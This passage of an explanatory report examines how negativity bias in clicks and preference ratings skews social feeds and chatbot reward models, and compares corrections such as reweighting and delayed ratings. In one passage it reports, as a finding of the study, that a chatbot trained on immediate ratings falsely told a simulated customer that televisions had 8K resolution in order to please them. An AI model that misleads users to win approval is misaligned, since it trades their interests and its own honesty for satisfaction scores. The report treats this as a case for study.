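| Participants' rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
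| Wanting to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also favoured posts that expressed sadness (+0.22), anxiety (+0.23) and hostility toward the other political side (+0.24), and the posts it selected left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms want people to come back.

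Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. But when asked, people wanted the engagement-ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the engagement-ranked political posts less. The political result is good evidence that a signal based on engagement skews toward negative content. It isn't conclusive, because the engagement-ranked posts differed in more than anger, and readers may have disliked something else about them.

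The result for all posts is harder to interpret. Participants slightly preferred a considerably angrier set of posts. They may have liked the posts' subjects or quality enough to put up with the anger, or they may not have minded it.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. People also follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the chronological posts already reflect some of its influence, and the audit may understate its full effect.

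### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten. Ties were common with only three possible scores, and the researchers broke them at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, fewer partisan posts and less political hostility.

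Almost all of the reduction in partisan posts came from removing posts by the other political side, which left a larger share of like-minded posts. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The new feed did not clearly improve how readers felt about either side compared with Twitter's ranking.

When asked what they wanted to see, people in the Twitter audit still chose posts that attacked their opponents. This suggests that the clicks Upworthy gained from negativity about other groups may not have been only a reflex, since asking people what they want should make content they click on by reflex less appealing. Milli and colleagues conclude that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. They contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism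 toward people of the user's own race or religion.

Even if readers want this hostility on reflection, it may still be bad for the people it attacks, whose wishes don't affect the ranking.

The simulation had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer had more like-minded content. When people are indifferent between posts, a developer can apparently reduce hostility without overriding what people say they want.

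### Hiding toxic posts

Another way to test whether people want something is to remove it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, studied 742 people who had installed a browser extension, most of them after seeing an ad on Twitter. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, without telling them. It hid text if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed about 7% of what those users would have seen over the next six weeks.

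People used some of the sites slightly less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% drop) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%), with no clear change on Twitter. They also opened fewer comment sections, by 24% on Facebook and 13% on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit, which offset most of the decrease. A combined measure of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, and the evidence for this fall was weaker under a stricter method of estimating uncertainty.

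A ranking trained on engagement might therefore keep toxic posts. If engagement showed what people want, hiding those posts would also have made users worse off. A survey of 384 participants at the end of the study found no clear change in well-being or in the value they placed on keeping the extension for another month, but it was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm.

The same researchers then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out two practice posts. For some participants, the second post said its author hated Black people. For others, it said the author hated Mondays. Of two other groups, one saw an obscene insult and the other saw a milder post calling the reader misguided. Participants could open the comments under the post, but this earned them nothing. They then named the payment they would need to copy out 100 social media posts. The lowest bidder would get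 the job and be paid the amount of the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by naming a false price.

| Effect of the toxic version | Hateful post | Obscene post |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points, not clear |
| Payment demanded | +$0.62 | +$0.03, not clear |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, compared with 35 | 39, compared with 34 |

The hateful post made people more likely to click, even though they found it less entertaining. If the extra clicks meant that people wanted more such posts, they should have accepted less money for the job, but they asked for slightly more. That result was no longer clear when the researchers left out participants from a pilot study, so the evidence that clicks and welfare move in opposite directions is weak. In the paper's January 2025 abstract, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote that the two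 "are not necessarily aligned", but they had dropped that statement by May 2026.

In theory, people can click on things they don't want. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show that a site funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if the content keeps them there longer. Someone might hate coming across an insult and still be unable to resist reading the replies. In the model, a site funded by subscriptions loses this incentive if its value to users doesn't depend on how many others use it, because harmful content lowers what people will pay.

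A later experiment weakens the argument that people would be better off without toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analysed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so the disruption to the feed wasn't the cause.

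Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations when toxic posts were hidden, and the harm was concentrated among heavy users of Facebook and X, where more of the posts come from people the user knows. The researchers think toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, so hiding them also hides what friends and political allies are arguing about. Another possibility is that seeing others behave badly makes people feel better about themselves. The social explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers added the loneliness questions partway through the study. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled also dropped out of the main analysis, though at similar rates whether or not toxic posts were hidden from them.

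If the result holds up, some engagement with toxic posts reflects something people value, even if they don't value the toxicity itself. A developer would also be wrong to treat all of that engagement as bias.

### When attending to bad news is sound

People may also be right to pay attention to things they don't enjoy. Suppose that missing a real danger does 100 units of harm and responding to a false alarm does 1. If the danger has probability p, ignoring the warning does 100 × p units of harm on average, and responding does 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/101, so it is worth responding to a warning once the danger is about 1% likely. Over 100 warnings that are each 2% likely to be true, someone who always responds will be wrong about 98 times and suffer about 98 units of harm, while someone who ignores them all will be wrong about twice but suffer about 200.

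Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle helped to develop, applies this reasoning to evolution. If one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than another, natural selection should have favoured a bias toward the less harmful mistake, even if it led to more mistakes overall. Running from a harmless rustle in the grass wastes a little energy, but ignoring a predator can be fatal. The theory also predicts too much optimism when missing an opportunity does more harm than trying and failing.

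This supports the precaution view, but the argument works only if an alarm is evidence of danger to the person who hears it. A villager who heard about a wolf attack had good reason to think wolves were nearby, but a news feed can draw on events anywhere in the world. A kind of accident that kills one person in a million each year will kill about 340 people a year in a country of 340 million. A feed could show everyone a new case almost every day, and each reader's risk would still be one in a million a year. With the costs above, ignoring that risk for a year costs 0.0001, while responding even once costs about 1.

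Milli and colleagues describe a similar argument by William Brady and colleagues. Brady and colleagues suggest that people developed biases toward moral and emotional information because those biases were useful, but that social media exploits them in ways that increase misunderstanding and conflict.

The reply is weaker when people lose very little by responding. If reading a headline means a loss of 0.001, a one-in-100,000 chance of danger is enough to justify reading it. Each click may then be reasonable, but if the feed shows more of the same after every click, the small losses can add up to a large one.

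The reply is also weaker for questions people ask a chatbot. Someone who asks about their own headache has a reason to read about warning signs, which help them judge their risk. The deaths mentioned in the alarming answer don't help with this.

### Why choices can't settle the matter

Suppose that 60 people in 100 choose an alarming item over a calm one, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as a difference in value of 0.41. If people also have a bias toward alarm, the 0.41 is the sum of two unknown quantities:

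log-odds of choosing the alarming item = difference in value + bias

The table gives three of the infinitely many combinations that fit. The last column assumes that the model gave alarming answers 20% of the time before training, the same rate as for gloomy answers in the earlier example. It shows how often the model would give alarming answers after training at η = 0.1 if training followed people's values without the bias.

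| What people think of the alarming item | Difference in value | Bias | Alarming answers after training on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer it | 0.41 | 0 | 94% |
| They are indifferent | 0 | 0.41 | 20% |
| They dislike it | −0.2 | 0.61 | 3% |

A developer who trains only on the choices will get 94% in all three cases. More votes will make the 0.41 estimate more precise but won't help separate it into value and bias.

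*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what a person wants, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

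An observer might hope to solve the problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
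- The person always does what they want least.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. For any sensible explanation, there is also another that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is irrational in the opposite way.

These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a specially designed one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible account would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

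In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, though she wants opposite outcomes. Knowing how she reached her decision could help distinguish the two cases, which suggests that how people arrive at a click matters as well as the click itself.

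To avoid the problem, an observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People rely on such assumptions whenever they call a friend's choice foolish, and they often agree with one another. A fixed β in the Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it leaves out systematic bias.

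Another possible assumption is that people's choices are closer to their real preferences after they read both items in full. Suppose that the 60 to 40 split in favour of the alarming item becomes 45 to 55 after a full reading. The log-odds are then −0.2, so on this assumption people prefer the other item and their first choices had a bias of 0.61, as in the last row of the table. The numbers can't prove the assumption, because someone could argue that the first choices were sincere and that careful reading made people choose what a sensible person would choose.

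Error management treats biases as sensible strategies for the environment in which they evolved, but this probably can't settle whether people want what they click on. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea and find it extremely difficult to apply in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

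Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model around one such assumption. They compare a website to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

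- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The average length of a visit and its net value to the reflective self are then

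items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) items, which have no value to the reflective self, so it loses W on each. If the reflective self's total would be negative, the user stays away. The table gives examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | Items the reflective self wants | p | Items viewed | Net value |
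|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 10 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Making the feed more worthwhile and making it more moreish both lengthen a visit from 10 items to 14, but the first change raises the net value from 5 to 7 and the second cuts it to 1. A site that measures only visit length can't distinguish the two. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits will get longer until the user suddenly quits. The harm comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from greed, because the site's goal in this model is to make them happy.

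In the model, a more moreish item can be better for the user, because an item can appeal to both selves. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.9 when p is close to 1, and that the reflective self still wants 10 items. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with a net value of 6. Visits are longest when p is about 0.9, where the net value has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't discuss negative content, but their model applies to it easily. An alarming headline with a useful warning is both hard to ignore and valuable to the reader, while the daily report of a one-in-a-million accident is hard to ignore but has little value. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so whether people come back is better evidence of what they value than how long they stay. But a failure to return is ambiguous, because people may stay away from a feed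 that is dull or from one they find too hard to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming from the start that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Their model gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self gets from the extra items. This seems fair for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling through news of disasters, but it is harder to defend for someone who enjoys crime stories and is merely embarrassed to say so.

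### How far to trust what people say

The usual objection to surveys is that people may be embarrassed to admit what they like, and so say they want sober reporting because it sounds respectable, then read about murders. If so, a ranking based on stated preferences could skew toward positive, or at least worthy, stories.

The Twitter audit gives some evidence that participants weren't only trying to look respectable. If they had been, they would probably have rejected all hostile posts, but they asked for posts that attacked their political opponents. They may consider such attacks respectable, however, so the audit can't rule out that people hide their preference for content they are ashamed of enjoying.

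*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* used a method that estimates how common such tastes are without asking anyone to admit to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues offered some participants three harmless accounts to follow on X, and offered others the same three plus one that posted toxic political content. Participants reported only how many accounts they wanted to follow, not which ones. If the average were 1.2 with three accounts and 1.3 with four, about 10% of people would want to follow the toxic account. A developer could use the same method to estimate how many people want alarming headlines.

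Stated preferences can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which merely reordering the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Rating twenty posts in a row is also tiring, although Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks.

People may be wrong about what is good for them even when their answers are sincere and stable. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans said that social media amplifies negative and hostile content but shouldn't. The 2026 experiment suggests that some people feel worse when that content disappears. Its participants didn't choose to have toxic posts hidden, though, and people who did might react differently.

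On balance, stated preferences are better evidence than clicks of what people want on reflection, provided that people have seen the whole item and can answer privately. People click on a headline before they have read the article, so they can't yet have a considered view of it. But a survey answer is only one kind of evidence about a person's interests. For the headache answers, a developer could ask users a week later whether they had been more frightened than necessary, and check whether those with warning signs had seen a doctor.

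## Corrections and what each one costs

A developer who suspects a valence skew can discount some of the raters' choices, change the training pairs, adjust the scores or collect a different kind of response. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on other biases, such as a preference for long answers, so their effect on negativity bias is partly a guess. People sometimes click more on negative wording, but raters mildly penalise it in chatbot answers, so a correction that works for headlines could make a chatbot's skew worse.

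### Discounting suspect choices

Horter and colleagues keep all the raters' choices but lower the rationality parameter, β, for those that look biased. A language model acting as a judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, then estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The value of β for that choice is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how steeply β falls around it. In the larger of two tests, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β fell from 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.3 to 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5. A choice with a β that low has hardly any influence on the reward model.

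Lowering β equally for every choice wouldn't help, because it only stretches the scores and leaves the same answers ahead. Horter and colleagues tried several fixed values, and none worked. Discounting every choice on a question that invites bias also failed. In the smaller test, it produced 9.4% correct answers, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the rater's choice. Discounting the whole question throws away useful evidence from raters who avoid a tempting mistake.

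Both tests used multiple-choice questions with a known best answer. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy but not negativity bias. The larger one, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), has 30,000 tests of 30 biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses the same tests, notes that they include loss aversion and were chosen for their relevance to managers' decisions. The main results are averages over 29 biases, and the questions are very different from a choice between a calm answer and an alarming one.

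Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters rather than using human ones. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one, which implies a reward gap of about 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. Their KL penalty weight, η, was 0.04. At that value, the formula for the ideal trained model predicts that the model will give biased answers almost every time, and it did so when trained with an ordinary fixed β.

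| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model got 42.4% right before this training, so the adjusted version improved even when most of its labels were wrong. Its score on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed. On BRU, the adjusted version also did far better than the fixed-β versions, but with only 21 test questions, it wasn't clearly better than the untrained model.

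The gains depended heavily on how often the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to correct the judge where it consistently pointed the wrong way, but nobody has equivalent examples for how alarming a reply should be.

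The main drawback of this method is therefore that it relies on the judge's idea of bias. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the alarming headache answer, which puts it 0.41 points ahead of the calm one when β is 1. If the judge suspects that fear drove all of those choices and gives them a β of 0.05, while giving choices of the calm answer 0.95, the calm answer comes out about 3.3 points ahead, overruling the majority. That is an improvement if the alarm was unfounded, but if the raters were responding to a warning that the calm answer lacked, the model learns to leave warnings out.

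Horter and colleagues added random errors to the judge's estimates and found that the method still did more good than harm, even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. This test doesn't cover a judge that consistently mistakes caution for bias, because those errors aren't random.

### Changing the training pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* keeps the raters' choices and adds new pairs of answers. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a certain stylistic habit, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the habit to the rejected answer. They then labelled the originally preferred answer as better than the rewritten one. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs should stop giving answers higher scores for jargon.

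After the correction, disagreement between the reward models and the majority of three human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs, and the models' average score on RewardBench was essentially unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting.

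The two increases were overcorrections. The reward models had favoured flattering answers less often than people did, and lists about as often, so training on pairs that penalised these habits moved the models further from human judgement. The researchers didn't test valence, but correcting for it could easily have the same effect. Arena's voters already mark down a negative tone, and a reward model trained on such votes has probably learned to do so too. Adding thousands of pairs in which the alarming version loses would then increase the model's skew toward positive answers.

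Checking the direction of the bias first is cheap. For most of the habits, the researchers collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs and paid $1 per submission, or around $300 per habit. A developer could do the same with calm and alarming versions of the same answers. If a correction is needed, it would be safer to make some losing answers alarming and others soothing, so that neither tone becomes a sign of a bad answer.

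Reweighting changes how much the existing pairs count instead of adding new ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs, then estimated, for each pair, how the model's performance on a benchmark would change if that pair counted slightly more. They gave more weight to pairs that pushed the model in the desired direction and less to those that pushed it the other way, and trained it again. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

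The benchmark, RM-Bench, has short, detailed and formatted versions of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer does in "Hard" ones. A reward model that relies on length therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard, so Wang and colleagues aimed for better results on Hard while accepting worse results on Easy. They also tried setting separate goals for subjects such as mathematics and chat.

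| Accuracy of the reward model | Original | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Comparisons with matching styles | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Easy comparisons on safety questions that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, the reward model gained 14.2 points on Hard comparisons but lost 14.0 on Easy ones. It lost much more on safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, where it chose the right answer only slightly more often than it would by chance.

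Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred answer was at least twice as long as a rejected refusal. The correction had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 as if they showed a preference for length, although the longer answers were better for other reasons. When the team reset those weights to 1, the loss on these questions shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. The finer target mostly avoided the problem, but it reversed 18.1% of the labels and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more.

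Estimating the effect of every pair also took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each target then needed a full retraining. The same weights worked well for smaller and larger Gemma models, so the estimates can be reused within that family, but they raised a Llama model's Hard score by only 2.8 points. SteerRM needs less computing because it suppresses formatting signals inside a reward model that is already trained. In the SteerRM paper's tests on another model, it gained 10.3 points on Hard comparisons and lost 5.5 on Easy ones.

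These experiments covered length and formatting, not valence. To use reweighting against negativity bias, a developer would need a benchmark in which the better answer is sometimes more alarming and sometimes calmer. Without questions where the more alarming answer is better, the correction could discard needed warnings, just as the correction in these experiments discarded justified long answers.

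### Holding tone constant

A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and subtract the effect of tone from the scores, much as Arena does in the regression it uses to rank models. This works if tone is unrelated to quality, but goes wrong when accurate warnings are both more negative and more useful than other answers.

Suppose a developer has 100 answers to health questions, 50 negative in tone and 50 neutral. A needed warning appears in 40 of the negative answers and 10 of the neutral ones. Each warning is worth 1 point to users. Raters also slightly favor negative answers, scoring each one 0.2 points higher than it deserves.

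The negative answers then score 1.0 on average (0.8 for their warnings and 0.2 for the skew), and the neutral ones score 0.2. A developer who measures only tone will see a gap of 0.8 and subtract all of it from every negative answer's score, although only 0.2 of it is bias.

| Answer | Value to users | Score from raters | After subtracting 0.8 for tone | After subtracting 0.2 for tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
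| Negative, with a needed warning | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Neutral, with a needed warning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Negative, no warning | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Neutral, no warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the model can write either a negative answer with a needed warning or a neutral answer that omits the warning but earns 0.5 for being clearer. Before the correction, the negative answer scores higher, 1.2 to 0.5. After the full subtraction, it scores lower, 0.4 to 0.5. The developer has replaced a small skew toward alarm with a larger one toward false reassurance.

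The remedy is to measure warnings as well as tone, so that the regression can estimate the effect of each separately. With perfect labels, it would find the true tone effect of 0.2. But if the developer's software misses half of the warnings at random, the estimate is still about 0.65, because the missed warnings remain concentrated among the negative answers. Counting every mention of danger would also introduce errors, since the mention of deaths in the alarming headache answer would count as a useful warning. Somebody with medical knowledge has to decide which warnings an answer needs, and this is likely to be the main expense.

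### Asking raters and users something different

Another correction, prompted by Christian and colleagues' suggestion about the wording of the raters' question, is to ask which answer is worse as well as which is better. The second question is most useful when raters see more than two answers. If a rater names the best and the worst of four answers, the developer learns the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the two middle answers.

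This correction takes more reading time, since each rater has to read four answers. It could shift ratings toward either more positive or more negative answers. A rater looking for the worst answer may pay more attention to flaws, and could then mark down the alarming headache answer for its tone or another answer for leaving out the warning signs. To find out which happens, the developer would need to include both kinds of flaw among the answers.

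Raters can also judge later, once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised simulated customers. In the main task, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature and had to rely on the chatbot to learn which of three products had it. Another language model played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and supplied the preferences for training.

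When simulated customers rated the conversation straight away, training raised their satisfaction but left them worse off. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had that resolution, when none did. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, the trained chatbot told the truth, and both their satisfaction and their actual benefit rose. Liang and colleagues report that a study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings.

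The immediate ratings had rewarded false optimism, so this is evidence that later ratings can correct a skew toward the positive, but it isn't a test of negativity bias. Simulation avoids the wait for real outcomes, but the developer has to trust the model that simulates them. Liang and colleagues argue that this model's mistakes at least don't reward the chatbot for misleading people, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

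Judging warnings in hindsight creates its own problem when a danger is rare. In the earlier example, each of 100 warnings is 2% likely to be true, and ignoring them all does about twice as much harm as heeding them all. If each warning went to a different person with a headache, 98 of the 100 would know a week later that theirs was unnecessary. If those 98 prefer an answer without the warning and the other two prefer one with it, the Bradley–Terry model scores the answer without the warning 3.9 points higher.

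A developer who later asks users whether an answer was worth their time should also record how much good or harm followed, and average those amounts. Training on the number of satisfied users alone would teach the model to reassure everyone.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook asked users a broader question in 2020, whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. That left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

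"Bad for the world" is a judgement about a post's effects rather than its tone, so raters might not apply it to a frightening but useful flood warning. The experiment gives a rough estimate of the downside of changing the question, which depended on how strongly the platform acted on the answers.

### What Facebook's angry reaction was worth

A platform can also keep the same responses and change how much each one counts, as Facebook did with the emoji reactions it introduced alongside the "like" button. Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal company documents to trace these changes in their *Washington Post* article, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

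| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

A reaction takes more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response, as Facebook reasoned in 2017, but that response isn't necessarily favourable. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, even encouraged users to press the angry button to show dislike, although this made Facebook show more similar content. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news.

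After the weight went to zero, the data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users' level of activity was unaffected. This is some of the best evidence that a platform can reduce a skew toward the negative with little loss of activity, because it comes from a real system with billions of users.

It doesn't isolate the effect of the angry reaction, though. In the same round of changes, Facebook raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Angry reactions were also fairly rare. A 2020 document put them at 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. That may be partly why removing them from the signal reduced activity so little.

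Facebook also raised the weight of sad reactions while removing that of angry ones, so the change wasn't a correction for negativity in general. Its staff considered sad reactions safer because they were less common on toxic posts and misinformation. Similarly, an AI developer who finds that one kind of negative response often accompanies bad content can stop counting it without penalising everything unpleasant.

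Some anger is justified, however. One employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Removing the signal also affects some publishers more than others. A 2019 analysis cited by Nieman Lab (2021) found that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. A correction that looks neutral can therefore shift attention between political sides, and the company may be accused of bias.

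### Feeds that turn down the loudest users

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, a team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post constantly.

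The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed throughout. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. According to Northwestern University, the new feed made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says instead that the feed did not judge content and only reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. The difference matters for warnings because a feed that filters by language may also hide justified anger, while one that limits each person's influence leaves an ordinary user's bad news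 alone.

The engagement feed didn't clearly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so this experiment gives little evidence of what a platform would lose by abandoning it. Bluesky's users also lean left, and enjoyment during a tense two months may not predict whether people stay for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching people on X from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic one increased their engagement, so a company that switched people to a chronological feed should expect to lose some engagement.

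A larger trial found mixed drawbacks. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternatives to the rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, changing what 9,386 people saw for up to six months. One alternative moved insulting and outraged posts down and compassionate or well-reasoned ones up. Others added news or posts likely to interest both political sides.

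On average, the five changes reduced hostility between political sides by a small amount, 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Their reported experience worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible reasons for the worse experience: the team hadn't refined the feeds with users beforehand, and more news about political opponents may be depressing.

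The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that also changed its mobile feeds might see larger effects of every kind. Even so, a loss of 22 seconds a day is small, and the trial lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off. The earlier experiment in which researchers hid toxic posts outright caused a larger loss, reducing time on Facebook by 9%.

A calmer feed can also mislead people about what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that, in simulated social networks with 7,295 participants, engagement ranking made people overestimate how common partisan, moral and emotional posts were. A feed designed to bridge political divides contained fewer such posts, but its users underestimated how common some kinds of them were. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences reduced anger but left people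 with more posts from their own side.

All of these feed experiments concern hostile or outraged posts. None measured what happens to sober bad news, such as a report of a disease outbreak. A developer worried about false reassurance would most need to know this.

### The corrections compared

The risk ratings in the table are judgements based on how each correction works, because none of these studies measured false reassurance about a danger.

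| Correction | Evidence and what it covers | Cost | Risk of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β for suspect choices | Large gains on multiple-choice tests with simulated biased labels | Modest computing, and trust in the judge | High if the judge treats caution as bias |
| Add counterfactual pairs | Moderate average gains on five stylistic habits, with two made worse | Rewriting, retraining and a small human check | High if the alarming version always loses |
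| Reweight training pairs | Large gains on hard comparisons of length and formatting | 14 points on easy comparisons, about 2,000 GPU-hours and retraining | High unless the benchmark includes needed warnings |
| Hold tone constant | Arena applies it to model rankings | Expert labels for needed warnings | High if the regression leaves warnings out |
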